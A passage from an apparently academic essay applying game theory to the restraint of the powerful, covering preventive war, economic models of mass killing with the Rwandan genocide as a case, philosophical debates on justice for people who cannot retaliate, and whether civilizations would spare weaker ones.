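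The limit has to remain in force after the declining state has lost its lead. A ceiling on weapons that take years to build is more reassuring than a promise of friendly policies, because the other side can detect a violation before the weapons are finished. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired two years later. The treaty gave Japan's rivals time to react but could not bind Japan permanently.

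States must also agree on the limit first. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. If the treaty will last for decades, a slightly higher limit is worth a long delay, and the rising state continues to grow while they bargain.

Transferring the sources of power can work faster. In the eighteenth century, states that gained territory often allowed their rivals to make matching gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. The first partition of Poland followed this pattern, with Russia, Prussia and Austria each taking Polish territory.

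### A third party that keeps the bargain

A guarantor could make the rising state's promise believable. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 80% to 50%. Afterwards, a third state might force the rising state to leave the declining state 0.75 per period. Without that help, the declining state would get at most 0.55 per period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the declining state keeps the peace if it believes the third state is at least 70% likely to act.

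Outsiders could also deter the attack by threatening to punish the attacker, for instance with lasting trade sanctions. In the same example, peace is worth 0.595 to the declining state and war is worth 0.72, so it would not attack if it expected the punishment to reduce the value of war by more than about 17%. But the outsiders would have to act when the winner was stronger than ever. Their threat is therefore most credible if they expect to be its next victims, as in the balance of power.

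A guarantee to the declining state has a different weakness. The guarantor has to be willing to confront a state that is growing stronger, perhaps decades after making the promise, when the guarantor's own power may also have declined.

### Doubt about whether the shift will come

Forecasts of national power are often wrong, so a declining state may decide to wait. Suppose its chance of winning a war will fall from 80% to 50% in the next period with probability u, and otherwise will never fall. With c at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, war follows only if u is above about 49%. A government that considers the decline slightly less likely than not can therefore keep the peace, provided the rising state is as generous as it credibly can be.

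The result changes if the danger returns in every period. Let u now be the chance in each period that the shift occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. The rising state can simply wait for it, and the value of waiting is

0.45δu/(1 − δ(1 − u)).

Peace cannot last if this is more than 0.28, which is all the rising state has left once its rival receives enough not to attack. With a δ of 0.9, peace fails if u, the chance per period, is above about 18%. With a δ of 0.99, a chance of 1.7% is enough. Uncertainty about a single event can support restraint, but for a patient state, a small danger that recurs every period is almost certain to happen eventually.

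The United States faced this kind of uncertainty after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. Some prominent Americans had called for a preventive war, but the government never attempted one.

The risks of war probably explain much of this restraint. The Americans had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued that an attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender. It also warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. None of these reasons depended on the Soviet Union showing similar restraint once it had its own bombs.

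## Dominant groups and the mass killing of minorities

After a war between states, most of the defeated population usually survives. Civil wars are more dangerous for civilians. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reviews studies of many countries and finds that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars.

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) ask whether a ruling group might kill civilians simply to keep more public money for itself. They count about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War, in which between 12 and 25 million civilians died. They don't deny that hatred plays a part, but they leave it out of their model to see how much self-interest alone could explain.

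### How killing changes the division of income

A country has two groups. Its government taxes what everybody produces and also receives income that needs little labour, such as oil revenue. The groups first decide whether to fight for control of the government and how hard. The winner then rules permanently, divides the public money and decides how many members of the other group to kill.

The winner has to give the losers at least a fraction λ of what they would get if everybody received the same amount. If the losers are 40% of the population and λ is 0.6, they get at least 24% of the money. Esteban and colleagues use λ to represent several pressures, including the risk of another rebellion, respect for democracy and demands from abroad.

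Each death reduces the share that the winner must hand over, but it also removes a taxpayer. Let N be the total population, A the size of the winning group, M the number it kills, E the income from natural resources and R the tax revenue before any killing. Rearranged, the condition under which killing pays is

λE × A/(N − M) > (1 − λ)R.

The left-hand side reflects the resource income that the winners no longer have to share, and the right-hand side reflects the taxes they lose.

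Suppose that the winners number 60 and the losers 40, that taxes and oil each bring in 100, and that λ is 0.6.

| Losers killed, out of 40 | Public money | Survivors' share | Winners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 48 | 152 |
| 5 | 195 | 43.1 | 151.9 |
| 10 | 190 | 38 | 152 |
| 20 | 180 | 27 | 153 |
| 40 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

Killing a few people makes the winners slightly poorer, but killing more than ten makes them richer, and the gain per victim grows with the number killed. The winners therefore either kill nobody or kill as many as they can.

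This affects what outsiders can achieve by threatening to intervene. The winners kill nobody if foreign armies would step in after 8 deaths, but they kill 20 if the armies would wait until 20 had died.

In the example, exterminating the whole minority raises the winners' public income by only 8, or about 5%, and a lasting loss of trade or aid could easily cancel that gain. Esteban and colleagues leave out such costs because they don't change the general pattern, but they matter a great deal to whether the motive is strong enough to explain real massacres. The motive is stronger where natural resources dominate the economy. If oil brought in 400 instead of 100, extermination would raise the winners' public income by 21%.

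### When fairer treatment becomes dangerous

The next table shows how many of the 40 the winners would have to kill before they gained from it, at different values of λ and with tax revenue still at 100.

| Required fairness, λ | Oil income 50 | Oil income 100 | Oil income 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never pays | never pays | more than 20 |
| 0.6 | never pays | more than 10 | any number |
| 0.7 | more than 30 | any number | any number |
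| 0.8 | any number | any number | any number |

Killing can benefit the government financially only if λ is greater than the share of public money that comes from taxes. A government that can take almost everything from a minority gains little by killing it. If foreign donors or a new constitution then force the government to share more fairly, each living member of the minority costs it more. Esteban and colleagues conclude that a bad regime under pressure to treat minorities better may replace discrimination with elimination.

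In *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, Morelli (2016) warns against judging minimum standards for minorities or threats of intervention without considering a country's economy and social divisions.

Taken literally, the model implies that the dominant group always gains from killing when λ is 1 and the country has any resource income, so a perfectly fair country would be the most dangerous. That is implausible because the courts and elections that secure a minority's share of the budget usually protect its members' lives too. The danger is greater when a government expects that it will have to share but nobody can yet stop it from killing. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom Esteban and colleagues cite, similarly argues that regimes just starting to democratise are more likely to commit murderous ethnic cleansing than stable authoritarian ones.

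The form of the guarantee may matter as much as its size. Suppose the constitution reserved 24% of the money for the minority however few of its members survived. Killing 20 people would then reduce the winners' income from 152 to 137. The winners would gain only by exterminating the whole minority, since nobody would then be left to claim its share. Letting relatives abroad collect that share would remove this motive too.

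### What the minority can do

In the earlier game between rulers and their rivals, a ruler who spared others could hope to be spared in return. A ruling group in this model can't, because whoever wins the war keeps power permanently and ignores the other side's past conduct when deciding how to treat it. A minority that stays peaceful is treated the same as one that has fought and lost, except that it avoids the harm of the war.

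The smaller group's best protection may therefore be to win. In the first example, suppose that outsiders would stop the killing at 20. The larger group would kill 20 people after a victory, but the smaller group would kill nobody, because with only 40 members it would gain only by killing more than 40 opponents. Suppose also that each person has a private income of 4 and that a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on the war. If neither group intended to kill, each would have 80 at stake and an even chance of winning. The threat of a massacre raises the smaller group's stake to 181, so the group nearly doubles its spending and wins 69% of the time.

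When the two groups are similar in size, both may be prepared to kill, and if so, both fight harder. In either case, the smaller side is willing to spend more on the war because it could be eliminated afterwards. A real minority may not have the money or weapons to do so.

### Evidence from many countries

Esteban and colleagues found that 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 involved mass killings, while none of 23 wars between states did. If both kinds of war had carried the same one-in-three risk, the chance of no mass killings in 23 wars would have been about 1 in 10,000, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident. Esteban and colleagues argue that it arises because a foreign enemy has no claim on the winner's budget, however large its population. But an army at war with another state also controls fewer of the enemy's civilians, which could produce the same pattern.

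Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's main tests use a list of mass killings that the Political Instability Task Force compiled under the political scientist Barbara Harff. They follow both countries and individual ethnic groups over time to examine where killing occurred and which groups became victims. In the version published in 2015, they report that both analyses confirm the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. In the earlier version, they also find that autocracy no longer significantly predicts mass killing once they account for its tendency to continue from one year to the next and reduce the bias from omitted factors.

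Following ethnic groups is better than comparing whole countries, because a country's average wealth or type of government cannot explain why one minority was attacked and another in the same country was not. But it doesn't establish the motive. Oil income can pay for weapons and militias, so it could make killing easier for a government that already wanted to kill. Violence could also make a country more dependent on oil, since war can destroy farms and factories while leaving the oil wells running. Changes in world oil prices would be a better test, because a massacre in one small producer seldom affects them.

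The claim about fairness is harder to test because researchers cannot observe λ directly, and foreign pressure for elections or power-sharing often comes when a regime is already in trouble. If killing follows, the regime's fear of defeat may have caused both the agreement and the massacre.

Earlier research on income only partly supports the theory. In the model, low productivity makes killing more likely because the victims would have paid little tax. Some studies find fewer mass killings in richer countries, but Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat found the risk was highest at intermediate levels of income.

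Esteban and colleagues illustrate their theory with Darfur, in western Sudan. Government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians there in 2003, when oil was becoming more important and peace agreements elsewhere in Sudan had raised expectations of elections. Estimates of the death toll range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million people had to leave their homes. All the dangerous conditions were present, but Darfur is weak evidence for the theory because it was chosen to illustrate it.

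In their model, expulsion and killing are equivalent because both reduce the number of claimants. But expelled people can return with an army, as happened in Rwanda.

### Rwanda after the Arusha accords

Most Rwandans were Hutu, and the largest minority was Tutsi. Violence that began in 1959 drove many Tutsi abroad. In October 1990, refugees and their children invaded Rwanda from Uganda as the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF). President Juvénal Habyarimana's government signed a peace agreement with the RPF in Arusha, Tanzania, on 4 August 1993. Under the agreement, the RPF would hold 5 of the 21 cabinet posts and supply 40% of the soldiers and half of the officers in a merged army.

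Habyarimana then followed what *Environmental Scarcity and Violent Conflict*, a study of Rwanda, calls a two-track policy. He appeared to cooperate with international efforts to carry out the accords while using militias to stay in power.

An expected loss of power can make violence attractive even to people who would accept a reliable compromise. Suppose a faction values ruling alone at 1, sharing power at h and losing power completely at 0. It believes that the agreement will hold with probability g and that its rival will otherwise take everything. If it wrecks the agreement by mass violence, it expects to keep power with probability w. It chooses violence if

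w > gh.

With w at 0.3 and h at 0.5, a faction keeps to the agreement only if it thinks the agreement has at least a 60% chance of lasting. A faction that would get only 0.1 from sharing prefers violence even if the agreement is certain to last. Foreign troops can help by making the agreement more reliable and violence less likely to succeed. If they reduced w to 0.04, even the second faction would hold back as long as it thought the agreement had at least a 40% chance of lasting.

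Events after August 1993 made restraint less likely on both counts. In October, Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered Melchior Ndadaye, the country's first elected Hutu president, and massacres followed. *Environmental Scarcity and Violent Conflict* describes how Habyarimana and the CDR, an extremist Hutu party, used the killings to spread fear of the RPF. Hutu politicians who had doubted the RPF's promises now had more reason to.

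The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. In January 1994, an informant told their commander that extremists planned to kill some of the Belgian soldiers to make Belgium withdraw. On 6 April, somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane, and who did it is still disputed. The next day, Rwandan soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian soldiers sent to protect her. Belgium withdrew its troops, and on 21 April the Security Council reduced the mission to 270. Stettenheim, in a study of why the accords failed, estimates that the genocide killed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 people.

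The plan to drive out the Belgians suggests that some of the organisers were thinking about who could stop them. But the killing doesn't fit Esteban and colleagues' mechanism very well. The agreement fixed the RPF's posts and its share of the army, so killing Tutsi farmers did not reduce either. Rwanda also had little mineral wealth, though foreign aid could take the place of oil in the model. But a government that expected donors to leave after a massacre would have had no aid to protect.

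The first victims also included Hutu politicians who supported power-sharing. This suggests a struggle among leaders, whereas Esteban and colleagues assume that each group acts as one. Storey's *Structural violence and the struggle for state power in Rwanda* argues that the Arusha process was more part of the problem than of any solution because it increased tensions within the elite. In the calculation above, leaders of the same group can have very different values of h. The CDR had no place in the planned transitional government, so its leaders had little to lose if the agreement collapsed.

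It is harder to say that the accords caused the genocide. Extremists had already organised massacres of Tutsi between 1990 and 1993, and without an agreement the war would probably have continued. One case cannot show whether a different agreement, or the same one backed by more troops, would have prevented the genocide.

The organisers did not escape punishment by killing their victims. The RPF's army, which was largely out of their reach, resumed the war on 8 April and had won it by 18 July. A United Nations tribunal in Arusha later convicted many of the leaders. If the organisers had foreseen this, they would have had a strategic reason to stop.

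### Ideology, fear and coercion

Scholars disagree about why the Rwandan genocide happened. Lemarchand's survey of the research, *Rwanda* (2013), finds nothing close to a consensus on mass killings of this kind.

Ideology helps to explain why the killers treated all Tutsi, including small children, as enemies. Léon Mugesera, a politician in Habyarimana's party, told a rally in November 1992 that the mistake of 1959 had been to let the Tutsi leave. His speech combined racial hatred with the strategic argument that exiles come back. Ideological and strategic explanations are hard to separate here because an ideology can determine whom a leader regards as a future threat. But hatred alone doesn't explain the timing of the killings, since it had existed for decades.

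Fear fits the timing better. Many Hutu had seen an invasion from Uganda and the murder of an elected Hutu president in Burundi. In April, their own president was dead and the RPF was advancing. Unlike the greed in Esteban and colleagues' model, fear can lead people to kill even when they expect no income from it. But extremists deliberately encouraged this fear, so it was partly a tool of the leaders' strategy.

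Those who killed often had different motives from those who ordered the killing. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers in Rwandan prisons and found that pressure from other Hutu and wartime fear mattered more than long-standing hatred of their neighbours. Prisoners have a reason to blame others, but events in the southern prefecture of Butare also suggest that local authority mattered. Its prefect, a Tutsi, opposed the violence, and large-scale killing began there only after the government dismissed him in mid-April. Soldiers and militiamen arrived from elsewhere, and Butare became one of the places with the most deaths.

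## People who can never retaliate

The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had an enemy army to fear, even though most of their victims could not fight back. Other people who depend on the restraint of the strong have no army on their side. A baby cannot retaliate yet, and a person born with a very severe disability may never be able to. If self-interest is the only reason for restraint, it is not obvious why anyone should spare such people or give them what they need to live.

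### Hobbes and Hume

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in power because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining others who are in the same danger. No one is strong enough to ignore everybody else, so everybody has a reason to want peace.

Hobbes's argument leaves out anyone who can neither plot nor fight. Allies could still protect such a person, but the allies Hobbes describes act because they are in danger themselves. If the strong threaten only the helpless, nobody else has that reason to protect them.

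In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He wrote that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own no property. In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier concludes that Hume limits justice to people who are roughly equal in their ability to make others feel their resentment.

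Hume knew that people could abuse this reasoning. European settlers in the Americas were tempted to think themselves as superior to the native peoples as humans would be to the imaginary creatures, and abandoned both justice and humanity towards them. He also remarked that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in slavery everywhere, but that women could usually break up the alliance. A weak group may be safe if it can divide the stronger one, which the imaginary creatures cannot do.

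Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that Hume regarded humane treatment as a duty. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that a father has a duty to care for his children, and that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of what he doesn't need to people in want. British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local property taxes. Hume's weak creatures therefore have moral protection, but it depends on the sympathy of the strong.

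### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a harsher conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tries to derive morality from a bargain among rational people who start with no concern for one another. By cooperating, they can produce more than they could separately, and philosophers call the extra the cooperative surplus. Each person accepts limits on his behaviour because the others accept limits in return.

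Someone who adds nothing to the surplus has nothing to bargain with, and as in the first section's elimination game, a stronger party's patience does not protect him. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit. He told readers who found this intuitively wrong to trust the theory instead. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes a summary by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne that adds children and future generations to the list.

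This exclusion is the basis of the vulnerability objection to theories that explain justice as mutual advantage. Critics argue that a theory cannot be a theory of justice if it implies that nothing is owed to the people who most need protection. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, calls the objection one of the main reasons such theories have never become dominant. She also distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability, being unable to produce anything that others want and being unable to threaten anyone. The strong would gain neither goods nor safety from an agreement with someone who is vulnerable in both ways.

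### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replies that the objection assumes that only people who add to the surplus can claim a share of it. He constructs a game to prove that a society based on mutual advantage can do without this contribution requirement. He returns to the argument in his book *Strategic Justice* (2018), where he presents justice as a body of social conventions.

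In Eriksson's game, people meet in pairs over an indefinite number of periods, with new partners each time. One person in each pair, the provider, produces a good and offers the other, the recipient, a share. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything. Most people move at random between these roles, but some may be inactive all their lives.

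The strategy that protects inactive people relies on a public record of who is innocent and who is guilty:

- A provider offers half to an innocent recipient and nothing to a guilty one.
- Anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects every offer from a guilty one, however generous.

People who are always inactive never make an offer, so they never become guilty. Everyone else must share with them or lose the cooperation of the whole community. Here, ordinary neighbours who were never harmed themselves do the punishing. In other settings, a stronger stranger or the victim's allies might do it.

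### An example with a hundred people

Suppose there are 100 people, 10 of whom are permanently inactive. In each period, 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are temporarily too ill to act. Each provider produces one unit, and utility is the square root of a person's share, as in the earlier example of two parties dividing public money. A share of half a unit therefore gives a utility of 0.71.

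| Whom providers share with | Average utility of the 90 | Average utility of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everybody except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.56 | 0 |

The 90 do better if everyone shares with everyone than if providers share only with active recipients. They give up something when they meet an inactive person, but gain more when they are inactive themselves.

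Vanderschraaf also considers a person who meets only inactive recipients when she provides. He finds that she still gains from universal sharing if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. If everybody shares, she gets 0.7071, the square root of one half, in every period. If providers share only with active recipients, she gets 1 when she provides and nothing when she is inactive. If she is inactive a fraction z of the time and provides the rest of the time, she averages 1 − z, which is below 0.7071 when z is above 0.2929.

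### Needing help and fearing punishment

People often confuse two arguments for helping those who cannot retaliate. The first is that I may become vulnerable myself. The second is that others will punish me for refusing to help, even if I never become vulnerable.

The 90 prefer universal sharing to sharing only with active people because they could become vulnerable themselves. This gives a healthy provider a reason to want the rule, but by itself it doesn't give her a reason to obey it today. She would like others to help her when she is ill, but she would also like to keep the whole unit when she meets somebody who is ill now.

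That reason is fear of punishment. A provider who takes the whole unit from a permanently inactive person gains 0.29 once. After that, she gets nothing as a recipient, and active recipients reject her offers. She can still keep everything when she meets an inactive person, which happens in a third of periods, so she averages 0.33 instead of 0.71. She therefore shares if her discount factor δ is at least 0.44.

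The punishment can also restrain people who will never need help. If somebody who is a provider in every period becomes guilty, she keeps the whole unit in the 60% of her meetings that are with inactive people and gets nothing in the rest. That is worth 0.60 per period, compared with 0.71 from sharing, so she shares if δ is at least 0.73. But if she met only inactive people, nobody could reject her offers, and she would never share.

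Withholding a share from a guilty person is a more credible part of the punishment than rejecting a generous offer from a guilty provider, because a provider who withholds keeps more for herself, while a recipient who rejects is worse off. The recipient will reject the offer only if accepting it would also bring a punishment. If recipients accepted any offer, a guilty provider could keep almost everything. An ordinary able person would then share only if δ were at least 0.66, and the permanent provider would not share at any δ.

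Punishers also have to find out what happened, and a victim who cannot retaliate often cannot complain either. With the full punishment, an ordinary provider whose δ is 0.9 holds back if she thinks the chance of discovery is at least 9%, but one whose δ is 0.5 holds back only if she thinks it is at least 78%. Visits from relatives or unannounced inspections can therefore make a large difference to someone who cannot complain.

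### The rule that leaves the vulnerable out

The second row of the table is the difficulty for Vanderschraaf. The 90 average 0.74 if they share with one another, including any who are temporarily ill, but give nothing to the permanently inactive.

This arrangement is also an equilibrium. The only change to the strategy is that a provider's treatment of permanently inactive people no longer affects her record. A kind provider who shared with them anyway would lose 0.29 each time and get nothing back. The excluding rule requires slightly less patience than the universal one, with a threshold of 0.42 instead of 0.44.

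Eriksson's main objection is that rational egoists can gain more by excluding people who will never contribute, so she asks why they would set up a system that punishes exclusion. She adds that Vanderschraaf claims only that egoists can agree to share equally, not that they will.

Sugden has a similar doubt about a simpler game of his own. It is based on the collections that workers in some communities held, before Britain had a welfare state, when one of them was too ill to work. In the game, workers help only those in good standing. A worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing and regains it by making the next required contribution. Vulnerable workers, who can never contribute, can always keep their good standing.

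Suppose there are 20 workers, two of them vulnerable, and one worker falls ill in each period. A contribution costs 1 and is worth 3 to the person who receives it. An able worker gains 1.60 per period if the scheme covers everybody and 1.70 if it leaves out the two vulnerable workers. Skipping a contribution saves him 1 but loses him 51 if he falls ill in the next period, a 1 in 20 chance. He therefore contributes as long as the scheme has at least a 39% chance of continuing for another period.

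Including the two is only a small burden on the scheme, but Sugden denies that this makes the relationship mutually advantageous. He imagines such schemes growing out of informal agreements between two people, such as neighbouring farmers who help each other with the harvest. An able person would never make such an agreement with somebody who could give nothing in return.

### What might favour the protective rule

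Some philosophers reply that few people are unable to contribute. A person who cannot walk can do many more jobs in a city with ramps, and rehabilitation can help others work. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that people with severe disabilities can contribute simply by trusting others, which makes everybody more trusting. Eriksson answers that able people can also supply trust, and that egoists would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they got back more than they spent. These proposals would include more people, but not everyone.

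Vanderschraaf tries to narrow the possible outcomes with a condition called baseline consistency, which admits only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate if the size of the surplus changed. According to Eriksson, equal sharing passes this test, but so do other arrangements. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, objects that the condition relies on principles that come before the conventions.

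Uncertainty may help the vulnerable more, because if nobody could tell permanent inactivity from temporary illness, the able would have to choose between helping all inactive people and helping none. In the example with 20 temporarily ill people, the able would do better to help all inactive people as long as no more than 28 of the 100 were permanently inactive.

Errors in recognising the permanently inactive can outweigh the gain from excluding them. Suppose the able try to exclude only the 10 but sometimes mistake a sick person for one of them. They then gain from exclusion only if they make this mistake with fewer than 35% of the sick. If only one person in 100 were permanently inactive, an error rate of 3.5% would cancel the gain. Eriksson similarly thinks that people may have evolved a habit of sharing widely because keeping track of who could never contribute was not worth the trouble.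 But she also says that people with severe permanent disabilities are usually easy to recognise today. The habit could outlast the uncertainty in which it formed, but egoists who noticed the change would have a reason to give it up.

An able person might also worry that she will be excluded next. She gets 0.71 under universal sharing and 0.74 under exclusion, but she may get nothing if the others later decide that she too contributes too little. If she thinks the chance of this is above about 4%, she does better to defend universal sharing. The same fear keeps members of a ruling group from joining a purge that would expose them to the next one. This fear also restores Hobbes's confederacy, because people who might be excluded later share the danger of those who would be excluded now.

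This helps those near the boundary more than those far beyond it. If everyone knows that exclusion will be limited to people who have been inactive since birth, able people have no reason to fear it. Hume's creatures are worse off still, because no human could become a member of another species.

In the plot among three nearly equal rulers, uncertainty about who would be next made an attack more likely because the conspirators could hope to win everything. Here it makes exclusion less likely, because an able person gains only 0.03 from exclusion and could lose 0.71.

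Prospective parents have another reason to want universal protection. If each child has a one-in-ten chance of being permanently inactive, a parent prefers universal protection when she gives her child's welfare at least 79% of the weight she gives her own. But most parents will learn that their child is able and will then benefit from exclusion, so they have a commitment problem. The argument also relies on affection, not reciprocity. Eriksson observes that love cannot protect everybody, because parents die and some people have nobody else who loves them.

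Sugden offers a less calculating explanation. Once people follow the rule that everybody who is well should contribute, it is a small step to "everybody who is well should contribute if they can". Able people may also feel that it would be inhumane to exclude others from a scheme for something that is not their fault. In his account, people adopt the wider rule out of humanity, and reciprocity then sustains it, because each person has a selfish reason to follow it and people come to regard breaking it as wrong. That seems the most convincing answer to the problem of the second row, though it no longer relies on self-interest alone to protect the vulnerable.

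### How much a theory of justice should promise

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics often combine. The first is that a society based on mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game refutes this by providing an example in which they are protected. The second is that such a society does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt agrees but replies that no one should demand a guarantee from a conception of justice. The third is that protection is unlikely, and he calls for research into what makes it more or less likely.

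From the numbers above, this last complaint appears to be the serious one for people who are permanently and visibly dependent. Most other people are much easier to cover. As Van Schoelandt notes, societies do not treat sleeping people as acceptable targets. A sleeper can also retaliate after waking. People who fear a later illness can buy insurance while they are healthy, and justice can require the insurer to pay, but somebody born with a severe disability never had the chance to buy it.

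Eriksson also objects to dropping the contribution requirement for another reason. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of his bargain, when the bargain was supposed to explain them. But she argues that a rule requiring people to contribute only if they can is also a moral assumption, and that self-interested people who were able to contribute would have no reason to adopt it. She still credits the game with solving part of the problem, since it shows that egoists can share equally even when some contribute much less often than others.

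It also matters to whom the able owe their restraint. In the game, able people punish a provider who robs an inactive person, but they could instead agree to overlook the robbery, and the victim would have no say. Van Schoelandt mentions critics who would reject even reliable protection if able people owed it only to one another.

Vanderschraaf concludes that the real problem for justice as mutual advantage is that it may include too much, because once membership no longer depends on contribution, a society could punish people for mistreating embryos or some animals just as it punishes them for mistreating a disabled neighbour. The same flexibility also allows a society to include too little, because the people who keep the record of guilt and innocence also decide whose treatment counts.

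## Civilizations that expect to meet stronger ones

In Vanderschraaf's game, able people share with the helpless because their neighbours would punish them if they didn't. A civilization that discovers a weaker one on another planet may have no neighbours to fear. Only a civilization stronger than both, which neither has met, could punish it. Several writers on internet forums have argued that the prospect of meeting such a civilization can be enough to make the discoverer spare the weaker one.

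Suppose civilization B discovers the weaker civilization A, and a still stronger civilization C may later discover B. When two civilizations meet, each gets a payoff of 2 if the stronger spares the weaker. If the stronger exploits the weaker, it gets 3 and the weaker gets 0. Every civilization spares those weaker than itself, unless they have exploited somebody who had done nothing to deserve it. A has never met anyone weaker, so it has never exploited anyone.

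Let p be the chance that B will meet a stronger civilization and δ the discount factor for the time until then. Sparing A gives B 2 now and an expected 2δp later. Exploiting A gives it 3 now and nothing later. B therefore spares A if 2 + 2δp ≥ 3, or

δp ≥ 1/2.

For B to spare A, its discounted chance of meeting somebody stronger (the chance multiplied by δ) must be at least 1/2. That is B's gain from exploiting A, which is 1, divided by its loss if C exploits it, which is 2. With a δ of 0.9, the chance itself must be at least 56%. If C would destroy B and B had 20 to lose, a discounted chance of 1/20 would be enough.

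The probability of meeting a stronger civilization needed to make restraint worthwhile is also lower when the danger persists. Suppose B earns 2 per period if it lives alongside A and 3 if it eliminates A. In every later period, a stronger civilization arrives with probability p and destroys B if B has eliminated A. With a discount factor of δ, sparing A is worth 2/(1 − δ) and eliminating it is worth 3/(1 − δ(1 − p)), so B spares A if p is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is 5.6% per period when δ is 0.9 and 0.5% when δ is 0.99. Without the stronger civilization, B would eliminate A at any discount factor.

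The threat is credible because C profits from carrying it out. C gets 3 instead of 2 by exploiting B, and under the rule nobody will hold this against C. In most of the earlier cases, an outsider had to give up something to punish an eliminator.

### Parents, children and pensions

Economists studied chains like this long before anyone applied them to civilizations. In 1975 Peter Hammond described how each generation, though selfish, could support the one before it. In 1986 Jacques Crémer used a similar idea to explain why people keep working hard in organisations whose older members will soon retire.

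Suppose supporting an elderly parent costs 1 and receiving support in old age is worth 2. Frail parents can't retaliate against a child who neglects them. But if people support only parents who did their own duty, a child who neglects a deserving parent will get nothing in old age. The child therefore supports a deserving parent if 2δ is at least 1, the same condition as for B when B is certain to meet C. Refusing to support an undeserving parent saves money, so this threat is credible too.

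Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a folk theorem for players who live for a limited time and are gradually replaced. They can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives, and the periods in which they overlap, are long enough. The theorem holds without Rasmusen's condition for games with three or more players, that payoffs differ enough for some players to punish an offender without hurting themselves. In Kandori's construction, the punishers can collect their reward after the offender has died.

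Families have advantages that civilizations may lack. Parents can be fairly sure their children will outlive them, and the children see how their parents treat the grandparents. Two civilizations may meet only once, especially if the stronger eliminates the weaker.

The leaders who decide may also die long before anyone judges the decision. *Dynastic Repeated Games* models firms, political parties and other entities that outlive the individuals who act for them. A civilization is another such entity, and its leaders will fear a distant punishment only if they care about their descendants. If they value each year 0.1% less than the one before, then at the payoffs above, a stronger civilization that is certain to arrive deters them only if it will arrive within about 690 years.

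### When somebody knows it is the strongest

Suppose there are five civilizations, A to E, and everybody knows that E is the strongest. E has nobody to fear, so it exploits D whatever D has done. E is like the short-run players in Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin's *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (1990), who consider only what is best for them now. D foresees that a good record won't protect it, so it exploits C. By the same reasoning, C exploits B, and B exploits A.

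E will exploit D whenever its discounted chance of meeting somebody stronger is below 1/2, so it doesn't have to be certain that it's safe. D and the others will then respond as before. Even if A, B and C are all sure that they will meet a stronger civilization, this won't restrain B or C if everyone knows that E feels safe.

The chain is more secure if no civilization knows its own rank, but each easy victory suggests a high rank and so makes further conquest look safer. Suppose B knows only that it is stronger than A, and that every civilization's strength is drawn at random from the same distribution. The next civilization B meets is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three, so the chance that it is stronger than B is 1/3, which is too low to give B a reason for restraint. If B expects to meet two more, the chance that at least one is stronger rises to 1/2. A civilization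 that has met n others, all weaker, must expect to meet at least n + 1 more before it has a reason to hold back, even if it values the future as much as the present.

Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium. If every civilization exploits whomever it can, B loses 1 by sparing A and gains nothing. Let x be the share of stronger civilizations that treat good and bad records differently. B spares A only if δpx is at least 1/2, so when δp is 0.8, B has reason to follow the rule only if at least 62.5% of them already do. Supporters of the chain argument expect civilizations to reach the better equilibrium through learning, but below that share, self-interested civilizations would abandon the rule. Learning is also difficult when encounters are rare and the losers may not survive them.

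Ruthless civilizations might also grow faster. If two civilizations start out equal, and one grows by 2% a year while the other leaves room for weaker neighbours and grows by 1.9%, the first will be about 2.7 times as large after a thousand years. If life is rare, a civilization gives up very little by leaving room for it, so sparing weaker neighbours is easier. But it is then also less likely to meet a stronger civilization.

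### What the stronger civilization would have to know

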